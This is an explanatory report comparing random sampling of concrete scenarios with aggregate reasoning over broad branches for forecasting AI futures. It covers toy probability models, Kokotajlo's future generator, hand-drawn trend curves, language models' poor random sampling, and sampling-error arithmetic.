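# Sampling concrete scenarios and estimating broad branches: two ways to reason about possible AI futures

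## Why possible AI futures cannot be examined one by one

Anyone who thinks about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) has to reason about many uncertainties at once, including how fast the technology improves, which companies or countries lead, what governments do, and whether AI systems stay under human control. These influence one another and can combine in more ways than a person could examine. Forecasters have two main ways to handle this. In random sampling, a forecaster draws a few complete futures at random, in proportion to their probability, and studies them closely. In abstract aggregation, the forecaster sorts futures into broad groups and estimates the probability or consequences of a whole group from its general features, without examining each future in it.

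In this report, a *trajectory* is one complete course of events, with every uncertain question answered. A *scenario* is a written description of all or part of a trajectory, however its writer arrived at it. A *branch* is a set of trajectories that share some feature, such as all those in which governments reach an international agreement on AI.

### Counting the combinations

One yes/no question allows two trajectories, and each further question doubles the number, so n questions give 2^n. Ten questions give 1,024 trajectories, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. The number grows even faster when questions have more than two answers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses the example of ten questions with five answers each, which give 5^10, or 9,765,625, trajectories. Examining each of these for one minute, without breaks, would take about eighteen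 and a half years.

Researchers run into numbers like these in practice. The research organisation Convergence Analysis worked through two examples in a 2024 review of scenario methods. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would hold up under different courses of AI development. They used five questions with three to six answers each, which gives 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen questions with 47 possible answers in total, which gives 15,116,544. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, had the same problem in a much narrower field, cyberattacks carried out with AI. The type of attacker, the target and the method of attack gave 560 combinations before counting the ways an attack could unfold, and the researchers modelled only a small selection.

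Many combinations are absurd, and a forecaster should strike them out. But striking out 99% of BlueDot's 9,765,625 trajectories would still leave more than 97,000 to examine.

Hua and Belfield instead considered each question separately. This is manageable, but it hides how the answers interact. In an example from Convergence Analysis, a late arrival of very powerful AI might look better than an early one when timing is considered alone, because it leaves more time to prepare. But if such AI turns out to be easy to make safe, an early arrival might be better, since the benefits come sooner.

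Murray and colleagues point out that an expert can often estimate a broad event ("will this attacker get into the network?") from general experience, which covers routes the expert never spells out. Splitting the event into steps makes each judgment easier and shows where the danger lies, which a single broad estimate does not. But it leaves out any route that nobody wrote down, and experts who picture different mechanisms can give estimates for the steps that don't form a coherent course of events when combined.

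### A model with three questions

A small model makes the arithmetic visible. Its numbers are pure invention and forecast nothing.

- **A:** AI systems automate AI research by a set date. Probability: 50%.
- **B:** An international agreement limits AI. Probability: 20% if A happens, 10% if it does not.
- **C:** A serious loss-of-control incident occurs, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Probability: 30% if A happens without B, 10% if both A and B happen, and 5% if A does not happen, with or without an agreement.

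A *probability distribution* is a list of the possible answers to a question with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. For A it is simply 50% yes and 50% no. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as the 20% for B given A. To get the probability of a whole trajectory, one multiplies along it, at each step using the conditional probability that fits the answers so far:

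P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With three yes/no questions there are eight trajectories.

| A: research automated | B: agreement | C: incident | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 9% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 12% |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 28% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
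| no | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 4.75% |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 2.25% |
| no | no | no | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 42.75% |

Four of the eight trajectories contain an incident. Their probabilities (1%, 12%, 0.25% and 2.25%) add up to 15.5%, which is the exact probability of C in this model. The same table can be used to calculate probabilities within a branch. The four trajectories in which A happens form a branch with a total probability of 50%, and those with an incident account for 13 of the 50 percentage points. The probability of an incident given A is therefore 13/50, or 26%.

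Eight rows can be examined one by one, but the table grows as the questions become more realistic. If each of the three questions asks *when* an event happens, with six possible answers (in one of the next five years, or not at all), there are 216 trajectories. More probabilities must be estimated too. Six were enough to fill in the table above because the model assumes that an agreement makes no difference to C when A fails. Without simplifying assumptions of that kind, a full distribution over twenty yes/no questions takes 1,048,575 separate probabilities, far more than anyone could estimate carefully.

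### Two responses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can competently learn and perform all the tasks humans do. Kokotajlo (2020) observed in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that people reasoning about AGI tend to picture it arriving in a world much like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. He saw two remedies for this habit. One is to reason in general terms, hoping that the conclusions will survive unforeseen developments. The other is to list particular changes that might happen and check one's reasoning against the list.

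He drew up such a list of more than forty entries, including stagnation in computer hardware, much stronger tools of persuasion, a leak from a leading AI project and the sudden destruction of a strategically important place. In a note, he called both listing specific possibilities and reasoning in general terms valuable. He usually did the latter, so he thought there might be easy gains in trying a list.

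A list of forty possible changes, each of which either happens or does not, allows more than a trillion combinations, though some changes may exclude each other. To get from the list to whole futures, Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that combined entries at random. At this point, Kokotajlo's contrast becomes the one between sampling and aggregation.

A fuller description of the other approach, reasoning in general terms, came two years later in an argument about whether to trust it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, had published a series of conversations between AI safety researchers. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (Bensinger, 2022) opened a public discussion of them. One participant, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, imagined a critic complaining that to hold a probability distribution over futures,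 you would have to add up the probabilities of all the worlds in which an event happens, "such a ridiculously complicated operation for a puny human brain". Shah agreed that he doesn't do this and approximates instead.

In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* discussion, a commenter called Vaniver pressed Shah to say what he has in his head instead. Shah answered roughly that the basic objects are questions about the future, each with a probability distribution over several possible answers. His examples include how many organisations have a shot at building AGI at a given time, and what fraction of people agree that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is a problem. Answers to some of the questions make up an *incomplete possible world*, which is the same thing as a branch because it stands for all the complete worlds that fit those answers. To answer a new question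 quickly, he reasons abstractly from the answers already in place.

In the three-question model, "A happens" is an incomplete possible world that covers four trajectories. Someone asked how likely C is in this world might reason that automated research is risky and that an agreement would help but probably will not come, and answer "about a quarter" without examining any of the four trajectories. That estimate is close to the exact figure of 26%.

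Shah wrote that someone with more time could improve such an answer in several ways. They could add a question that seems important, which divides the worlds further, as B divides the branch in which A happens. They could consider how compatible the answers to two questions are, because by default they have only a separate probability for each. They could add many more concrete details to an incomplete world and look for contradictions. They could also rephrase the questions to make them depend less on one another. For example, if every judgement about the state of the world in a given year depends on how soon advanced AI arrives, it helps to ask about the state of the world a given number of years before the decisive period instead.

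Shah's account does not involve random draws. The detailed sketch comes close, but it is used to test whether a set of answers is consistent, and the thinker may pick any world for it. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the same discussion, brought up sampling. He described his own thinking as often a lot like "draw random samples", and said that when he notices an inconsistency he starts again with fresh ones. Because he can never fill in a sample completely, he builds up intuitions about which features go together, sometimes refines them by working something out in detail, and often talks only about the relations between broad features. Although Shah began from broad questions and Christiano from samples, they describe much the same mixture of the two methods. Both were reporting on their own minds, and both hedged. Shah called his sketch imagined in hindsight "and-therefore-false",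 and Christiano called his remarks a guess. Their reports are good evidence that the two methods combine naturally, but no evidence that the combination gives accurate forecasts.

Vaniver worried that someone who considers features separately will fail to notice when they conflict. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the example of a person who thinks about evenness and oddness, but never about an actual number, and so may claim to be imagining a number that is both. He recommended regularly producing at least one concrete case that has all the supposed properties. Shah agreed that his method has this weakness, but doubted that any limited human could avoid it. He also denied that the resulting errors must lean towards optimism. Treating "even" and "odd" as independent overestimates the chance that a number is both, giving 25% instead of zero. Treating "even" and "divisible by four" as independent underestimates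 it, giving 12.5% instead of 25%.

Shah's point holds in the three-question model. Multiplying the overall probabilities of A and C as if they were unrelated gives 7.75%, well below the true 13%, because automated research makes incidents more likely. Doing the same for B and C gives about 2.3%, well above the true 1.25%, because incidents are less common in futures with agreements.

Vaniver still had a point about plans. Someone searching for a solution picks combinations of features that look attractive, and some look attractive only because nobody has noticed that the features conflict. Vaniver cited hopes for cultured meat that, according to one analysis, required bioreactors to become both much bigger and much smaller. Shah replied with OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. Observers had listed many abilities it would need and thought it highly improbable that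 one algorithm would show them all, but by his account a fairly standard training method produced them all. He accepted, though, that errors become systematic when someone uses such estimates to search through many candidate solutions. It seems right to treat that case differently, because ignoring how features are connected can make an estimate too high or too low, but the estimate tends to be too high for a plan that someone chose because its estimate looked good.

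### Estimating, discovering and explaining

People examine possible futures for different reasons, and what works for one purpose may be useless for another. Estimating a probability has the strictest requirements. The model's 15.5% depends on weighting every trajectory by its probability, and a collection of vivid, well-described incidents cannot provide those weights.

When scenarios are used to find overlooked considerations, their variety matters more than how well they reflect the probabilities of different futures. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly as diverse and thought-provoking starting points for policy planning. Including all five does not imply that they are equally likely. Even an improbable scenario can reveal a contradiction in a plan or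 a question that nobody had thought to ask. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a similar distinction for governments. Some inputs to a forecast, such as trends in computing power, do help predict what will happen. But forecasting also clarifies the options for preparation, much as defence planners prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Judging that requires conditional probabilities. In the model, the 15.5% is less useful to a diplomat than the drop from 30% to 10% that an agreement brings once AI systems have automated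 research.

People usually explain their views to others through stories, because listeners can follow them. The forum post *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025) describes how this goes wrong. One side offers a specific disaster, the other offers a specific happy outcome, and each finds the other's story easy to refute. Their real disagreement is about the share of all possible scenarios that turn out well, which is harder to reason about and takes longer to convey. Christiano had noticed the same problem in the MIRI discussion. When people argue over whether some feature of a described world is likely, it is hard to tell a real objection from the fact that every specific world is unlikely. With ten questions of five answers each, the average trajectory has a probability of about one in ten million, so the author of such a story could agree from the start that it is improbable.

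## Drawing futures at random: dice, hand-drawn curves and language models

Kokotajlo and Bergal added a "Generate Future" button to their list of possible developments. Beside each development, the user enters the probability, between 0 and 1, that it happens in a way that matters strategically before advanced AI arrives. Every probability starts at 0. Clicking the button makes a separate yes/no draw for each development, so one with a probability of 0.3 comes up in about three clicks out of ten, whatever else comes up with it. The generated future is the list of developments that come up, with no dates, order or explanation. Users who don't want to choose probabilities can load preset ones, but Kokotajlo spent only a few seconds on each of these and asked people not to take them seriously.

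### Why independent draws make incoherent futures

The separate draws ignore every connection between developments, which Kokotajlo called a major limitation. In the three-question model, automated AI research (A) has a probability of 50% and a loss-of-control incident (C) has a probability of 15.5%. With those numbers in the boxes, incidents will turn up in 15.5% of futures, the correct share, but half of them will be in futures without A, because half of all futures lack A. In the full model, only about 16% of incidents (2.5 of the 15.5 percentage points) occur without A.

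Some entries contradict each other. One is computing hardware improving at least as fast as Moore's law, the historical trend of chips getting steadily more powerful, and another is hardware stagnation. Suppose a user gives each of these 40%, leaving 20% for something in between. Independent draws produce both in 16% of futures, although they can't both happen, and neither in 36%, instead of 20%.

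Kokotajlo suggests redoing any future that seems silly, or flipping a coin between two developments that seem to contradict each other. Both remedies remove the contradiction, but they change the probabilities. The user wanted each development to have a 40% chance. Redoing the absurd futures lowers that to about 29% (24 of the remaining 84 percentage points), and flipping a coin lowers it to 32%. To keep each at 40%, the user would have to merge the two entries into a single question with three answers and draw once.

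### Five years at a time

Kokotajlo also offered a second procedure that mostly avoids the problem. The user enters the probability that each development happens in the next five years, clicks to draw a random result, and treats it as what happened. They then revise all the probabilities for the following five years in light of that result and click again. A separate random draw for each year decides whether AGI arrives.

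This applies the rule for multiplying along a trajectory to whole periods:

P(whole history) = P(first period) × P(second period given the first) × P(third period given the first two) × …

This procedure takes far less work than specifying a full distribution over every combination. The forecaster fills in about forty boxes per period, because they need conditional probabilities only for the history drawn so far.

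Within each period, though, the draws are still independent, so if automated research makes an incident more likely in the same five years, the draws won't reflect that. Shorter periods would help but require more judgements. For forty entries over thirty years, five-year steps require 240 judgements and one-year steps require 1,200, and it is hard to believe that anyone would make the last few hundred with much care.

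### A run that reached AGI in 2029

Kokotajlo used the second procedure to write a future history starting in 2020. For 2020–2025 the button drew six developments:

- dramatically better computing hardware
- tools for predicting events
- a shift in favour of counterespionage
- new ways to make credible commitments
- a decline in society's ability to work out what is true
- the automation of human labour

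He wrote a short story around these. Then he rolled dice to see whether AGI would arrive in the next five years, and they put it in 2029. He revised his probabilities to reflect both the first five years and the coming AGI, and drew again. Nine developments came up for 2025–2030. Better hardware, prediction tools and counterespionage appeared a second time, and there were six new entries:

- tools that automate scientific research
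- tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems
- the consolidation of chip manufacturing
- a shift in public attention to AGI
- a change in investment in AGI
- new social movements concerning AI

Kokotajlo drew only these headings and one date at random, and he invented everything that connects them. In his story, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021, and about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs by 2025. He made the social movement from the second draw a reaction to those losses. The button produced only "a change" in investment, and he decided that it was a huge increase. He also decided that automated research tools build AGI and that one company gets there four months before its rival.

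The run stops before showing whether people stay in control of AI, which most readers would want to know. By 2030 one company has a superintelligent system that its staff do not fully understand, along with fairly good tools for inspecting it. Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure what would happen next and might write several endings. The list covers developments before AGI, so it has no entry for whether people stay in control afterwards.

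The order of the steps is also odd. The dice fixed the date of AGI before the second draw, so Kokotajlo had to choose probabilities for 2025–2030 that suited a world about to build AGI. This is mathematically valid as long as the probabilities for the events are conditional on the date. But the forecaster has to reason backwards from an outcome to what probably came before it, and Kokotajlo used chance partly to avoid that kind of reasoning.

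### Why use chance

Kokotajlo complained about how people usually invent detailed futures. They settle on some important feature, such as an AI takeover, and gradually add details that seem to fit. He noticed that he often filled in the past of a story to justify its present, "whereas in the real world the future flows from the past" (typo corrected).

In the three-question model, 84% of the futures with an incident also have automated research. Someone who starts every story with an incident and works backwards sensibly will therefore include automated research in about five stories out of six. Each story is reasonable, but a reader who takes the collection as a picture of the future will think automated research is much more likely than the writer's own estimate of 50%.

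Kokotajlo's other reason was that he doubted he could draw futures at random in his head. Even if he wrote down a probability for everything on the list, he did not expect a random future he imagined to follow those probabilities. His doubt seems justified, since psychologists have long found that people are bad at producing random sequences. A random-number generator can do the drawing, while the forecaster still sets the probabilities.

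### When the draws look too wild

Kokotajlo reports that using the button once led him to conclude that his probabilities were probably too high across the board, because the futures they generated were "too crazy". This inference is only sometimes sound, but the check is appealing because people who can't tell whether 10% is too high for a single development may still recognise when a whole decade of developments is ridiculous.

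Suppose a list has forty entries and each has a 10% chance of happening. The average future then contains four of them, about 1.5% of futures contain none, and roughly one in 24 contains eight or more. So a user who generates thirty futures should expect to see something quite wild, even if every probability on the list is right. A history of any real decade might look equally strange to someone reading it ten years in advance.

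A sampled future may also look crazy because its developments were drawn independently. Two developments can each be plausible even though one would prevent the other. In that case the user should fix the connection between them rather than lower their probabilities.

The user can tell these explanations apart by checking the average number of developments per future. This average is the sum of the probabilities in the boxes, so the user can work it out without clicking the button. Connections between developments affect how they bunch together but don't change the average. If the average future has too many big changes, some of the probabilities must be too high, and missing correlations can't explain the excess. If the average looks fine but particular combinations look silly, the problem is in the connections.

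It is still unclear how many changes are too many. Someone who pictures AGI arriving in a world much like today's, as Kokotajlo's list was meant to stop people doing, will find almost any generated future too eventful and will lower sensible probabilities. It would be safer to compare the total with a record of the past, for instance by listing forty changes that seemed possible in 1990 and counting how many had happened by 2000. The wild futures alone don't establish Kokotajlo's conclusion, though it may well be right, since someone who guesses quickly at each of forty probabilities can easily set them all too high.

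### Fifty curves drawn by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight (2025) used hand-drawn curves instead of dice. The post starts from one of the forecasts behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. That forecast uses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave AI systems tasks of varying difficulty, timed humans on the same tasks, and rated each system by the length of task that it completes half the time. The AI 2027 team raised the required success rate to 80% and asked when the length would reach a threshold somewhere between one month and ten years of human work. They took reaching this threshold as a sign that AI could do AI research by itself.

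Dynomight thought that a formal model added little here, because such a model basically predicts how fast one line on a graph goes up. Mathematical simulation is most useful when well-understood rules produce complicated behaviour, as in climate forecasting. When nobody knows the rules, a model still depends on made-up numbers, and the mathematics makes them harder to see. So dynomight plotted the data, scribbled 50 curves that felt like plausible continuations, and counted how many had crossed each threshold by a given year.

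| Task length | Curves that reach it by 2050 | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 |
| 1 year | 88% | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 |
| 10 years | 54% | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 |

The percentiles in the last row must cover only the 27 of 50 curves that reach ten-year tasks by 2050, when the chart ends. If they covered all 50, 90% of the curves would have reached that threshold by 2045, but only 54% reach it by 2050. The median of late 2037 therefore means that about 27% of all the curves reach ten-year tasks by then. A median over all 50 would fall no earlier than about 2045.

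The sharpest objection to the method also concerns where the chart ends. In a Hacker News discussion of *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, a commenter called Fraterkes argued that the answer to "how long will this take?" depends entirely on the scale of the time axis. If the axis ran to 2200 instead of 2050, one could draw the same plausible-looking lines over it. People judge a curve partly by its shape on the page, so a gentle bend that fills the chart looks reasonable whether the chart covers 25 years or 175.

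This seems right, and it is a serious problem, because the data don't determine where the chart should end. A forecaster can gauge the effect by drawing a fresh set of curves on a longer axis and seeing whether the dates move. Another commenter in the same discussion, MarkusQ, recommended plotting the same data in several ways and extrapolating each. The results should roughly agree, and if they don't, the difference can expose a hidden assumption.

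Every curve counts equally, so a forecaster who gives fast progress a 20% chance has to draw ten fast curves out of 50. After drawing one, they may feel silly drawing nine more that look almost the same, and may instead spread the curves evenly over everything that could happen. To make each curve a fresh draw, dynomight used an interface that showed only one at a time, but later accepted that the set had given too little chance to acceleration.

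If the forecaster has to know that fast progress deserves ten curves, they already have the probability and could simply state it. Dynomight's answer was that it is easier to inspect one's beliefs by imagining one possible future at a time than by naming the probability of reaching some level by some date. Whether this is true probably varies from person to person. The hand-drawn curves also lack the protection that Kokotajlo wanted from his button, because the person who holds the beliefs also draws the curves, with no random-number generator involved.

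### Asking a language model to draw

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes text by repeatedly picking the next word or piece of a word at random, using probabilities it computes. Asking such a model for an AI future a thousand times and counting the outcomes works only if the outcomes come up in the right proportions. Researchers have tested whether models get proportions right on much simpler tasks.

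Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models for random values from fifteen well-known probability distributions. When each of 1,000 values came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models failed the statistical test on all fifteen distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%.

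Small errors are enough to fail a test on 1,000 values, but many of the errors were large. One task was to output 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, much like a single box on Kokotajlo's list. With separate requests, eight of the eleven models missed by 27 to 32 percentage points, about the error a model would make by always answering 1. This task also produced the only success among all the tests that used separate requests.

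The experiment closest to writing futures had six models write 1,000 short descriptions of a person in a coat. The instructions stated how often each characteristic should appear. Seven coat colours were supposed to be equally common, but Llama-3.3 made 96% of the coats green. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%. Heights were supposed to have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but every model produced a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. A set of AI futures that varied too little in the same way would contain plenty of middling outcomes and hardly any extreme ones, which are often the reason for looking at futures.

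Language models can describe a probability distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet when they asked the same model to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

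Telling the model to follow a procedure did not help. In one version, GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7. In 200 attempts, every number it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which a Llama-3.1 model was supposed to output 1 with a probability of 75%. The model correctly divided the interval from 0 to 1 into two parts, but then wrote that it would make a "fair and transparent decision" to choose a number in the first part. This is close to what Kokotajlo worried his own brain would do.

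Among the newer models Jang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 30 percentage points on a 70/30 choice, and GPT-5.4 was off by 13. Developers have released stronger models since, and some may do better. But a user can't see the problem in any single answer, so anyone who wants to rely on a model's draws should ask it the same question many times and count the answers.

### Why training narrows the answers

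Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Jang and colleagues measured how this later training affects sampling. They used *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the observed frequencies match the target and 1 when the two don't overlap at all. For a choice between two answers, it is the difference between how often the model gives one answer and the target for that answer. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A scores 0.30.

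In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every training stage, the average distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44 in the later stages. A version of Qwen2.5 given much more training on text and code, without instructions, sampled about as well as its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-trained version scored 0.54, so extra training alone does not explain the rise. The base models did not sample well either, so instruction training seems to worsen an existing weakness.

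*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for part of this. Developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues found that people systematically favour familiar text. A base model already gives familiar text a high probability, so the training rewards answers for being likely. Researchers call the resulting concentration on a few typical answers *mode collapse*.

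A little algebra shows why a mild preference can have a big effect. In the standard mathematical account of preference training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is a number that sets how strongly the old probabilities hold the model back. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus for typicality equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability. Then the formula becomes:

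new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

An exponent of 2 turns a 70/30 split into 84/16, and an exponent of 4 turns it into 97/3. The common answer crowds out the other one even though people in this example find it only slightly more comfortable to read and nobody thinks it is better.

The narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some datasets, and that further training on examples can move a model towards the right amount of variety, whether it starts with too little or too much. This is compatible with the evidence from Jang and colleagues, because training that rewards one best answer teaches a model to repeat it, while training on examples with the right spread can teach the spread. For AI futures, however, somebody would first have to supply a large set of examples in the right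 proportions, which would mean already having solved most of the forecaster's problem.

### What the remedies achieve

The most reliable fix is to have the model give the probabilities and then draw from them with an ordinary random-number generator. Across five test distributions, this cut the average distance that Jang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o from 0.52 to 0.03. Asking for a list of 20 answers in a single reply worked equally well, because the model can base each answer on the ones already in the list and keep the proportions right.

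Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a way for the model to do the drawing itself. They told it to write a random string of characters first and then calculate its choice from the string. For example, to answer yes with a probability of 70%, a model could add up the numerical codes of the characters and answer yes if the last digit of the sum is from 0 to 6.

This can work even though models are bad at picking a single random number, because small biases cancel out over many characters. Suppose a model writes a string and chooses between two options according to whether the sum of its characters' codes is odd or even, and each code is odd 60% of the time. One character would give a 60/40 choice, but five independent characters bring it within 0.02 percentage points of 50/50. Misaki and Akiba proved that the error shrinks in this way as the string gets longer, provided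 the individual characters are not too lopsided.

They measured success by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, another distance that is 0 for a perfect match, and multiplied it by 1,000. The string reduced this distance by 50% to 99% in most tests. In one test, the model QwQ-32B was already close to an even split between two options, and the string made it slightly worse.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
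|---|---|---|---|
| State the probabilities and draw outside the model (Jang and colleagues) | Distance from five stated distributions, GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| List 20 answers in one reply (Jang and colleagues) | The same | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Vary the wording of the question and the order of the options (Jang and colleagues) | Distance from real survey results, GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Write a random string first (Misaki and Akiba) | Divergence × 1,000, two unequal options, GPT-4o | 117 | 10 |
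| Write a random string first (Misaki and Akiba) | Divergence × 1,000, nine unequal options, DeepSeek-R1 | 138 | 18 |

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask a model for several answers together with their probabilities. This might be more useful for futures than for the tests in the table, which all have a fixed list of possible answers. A model that gives the most typical reply to "describe a future" will keep describing the same one, but the most typical reply to a request for five futures with probabilities is a varied list. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this kind of prompt with simply asking for many answers at once, on questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 93% of the possibilities and the request with probabilities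 covered 87%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten separate lists of 20 answers, the answers came in almost exactly the same order each time. The model was constructing one well-proportioned list over and over. This hardly matters to someone who wants 20 varied futures to read, but someone who wants to estimate a probability by counting may learn little more from a hundred such lists than from one.

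None of these studies had a model generate AI futures, so using their results for that purpose is an extrapolation. They do suggest a method much like Kokotajlo's second procedure. The model reads the history so far and assigns a probability to each development in the next period. A random-number generator then determines which developments happen, according to those probabilities. The model writes up the result, revises its probabilities, and the cycle repeats. A model could make the 1,200 judgements of a year-by-year run, which a person would find tedious, and then repeat the run a thousand times.

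The draws would then be sound, and the accuracy of the results would depend on the probabilities. Jang and colleagues provide some evidence on how good those are. They also asked GPT-4o to state how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, and its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. That was much better than the 0.46 from simulating respondents one by one, but far from the 0.03 it achieved when the researchers told it the right proportions. The survey questions were about the present and had published answers, whereas a forecaster who asks for the probability of an international agreement in 2031 can't check the model's estimate in this way.

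## How many sampled futures are needed, and what simulation adds

Even fair draws give only an approximate answer, because a sample is finite. In the three-question model, a loss-of-control incident (C) has a probability of exactly 15.5%. In a sample of ten futures, the frequency of incidents can only be a multiple of 10%, and about 19% of the time (0.845^10) there will be no incident at all. The gap between the sampled frequency and the true probability is the *sampling error*.

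### The size of the error

To find its typical size, score each sampled future 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event has probability p, the average score is p. The *variance* of a score is its average squared distance from that average. With probability p the score is 1 − p above the average, and with probability 1 − p it is p below, so the variance is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

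The variances of independent draws add up, so the total of N scores has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing the total by N turns it into a frequency and divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For C, this gives a standard error of 11.4 percentage points with ten draws, 3.6 with 100 and 0.36 with 10,000. The sampled frequency is within two standard errors of the true probability about 95% of the time, so 100 draws will usually put C between 8% and 23%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

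The formula does not include the number of possible trajectories. Each draw either contains an incident or doesn't, and the probability that it does is the total probability of all the trajectories with an incident, however many there are. If C had the same probability in a model with BlueDot's 9,765,625 trajectories, 10,000 draws would estimate it just as accurately, even though about 99.9% of the trajectories would never be drawn.

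Questions about a branch take more futures to answer. In the model, an agreement lowers the risk of an incident from 30% to 10% once AI systems have automated AI research. Of 100 random futures, only about 50 will have automated research, and about ten of those will also have an agreement. The standard error on the estimated 20-point difference is about 12 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 3,600 futures.

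### Rare events

If an event has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of N sampled futures is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/N. So someone who samples 100 futures and finds no catastrophe can rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3%, and 3% would be alarmingly high for many catastrophes.

Estimating a small probability accurately is harder still. When p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of cases in N draws. A standard error of 10% of p therefore requires about 100 cases, which means 100,000 draws for a 1-in-1,000 event. A person reading one future a minute without breaks would need more than two months to read them all.

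### Choosing where the draws fall

*Stratified sampling* fixes in advance how many draws each branch receives. In the model, automated research (A) has a probability of 50%, so a forecaster could take exactly 50 futures with it and 50 without it. Incidents should turn up in about 26% of the first group and 5% of the second. Weighting each group by its probability gives the right answer:

0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 5% = 15.5%

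Stratified sampling reduces the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.5 points. It helps much more with estimating the effect of an agreement. If 50 futures have automated research and an agreement, and 50 have automated research without one, the standard error of the difference falls from 12 points to under 8. But the forecaster still needs another source for the branch probabilities in order to combine the groups.

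*Importance sampling* makes rare events more common in the draws and then corrects for it. Suppose a disaster requires three failures in a row, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A forecaster could draw each failure with a 50% chance instead, so that the disaster happens in 12.5% of the sampled futures. Each sampled disaster must then count for less, according to how much the altered draws favoured it:

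weight = true probability / sampling probability = 0.001 / 0.125 = 0.008

In 700 draws, the forecaster can expect about 88 disasters. Together they count as 0.7 of a disaster, so the estimate is 0.7/700, or 0.1%, which is the correct probability. The standard error is about 10% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 draws to be as precise. In this example the forecaster could multiply the three numbers instead, but that may be impractical in a model with many routes to disaster.

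Without the weights, the forecaster would report 12.5%, which is 125 times too high. People who write mostly disaster scenarios also oversample disasters, but they seldom know by how much, so nobody can reweight their scenarios.

### What three or five written scenarios show

If someone draws five futures at random, using sound probabilities, there is a 43% chance that none contains C. With three futures, the chance is 60%. An event missing from all five could still have a probability as high as 45%, and an event that appears in all five could have a probability as low as 55%. A single appearance is slightly more informative than it looks, because an event with a probability below 1% would appear in five draws less than 5% of the time.

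So with five random futures, we can tell nearly certain outcomes from very unlikely ones, but little more. We can't do even that with most published sets, because they weren't drawn at random.

### Letting a computer draw

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the results. Ten thousand runs can take seconds, but somebody must first reduce the future to quantities and equations.

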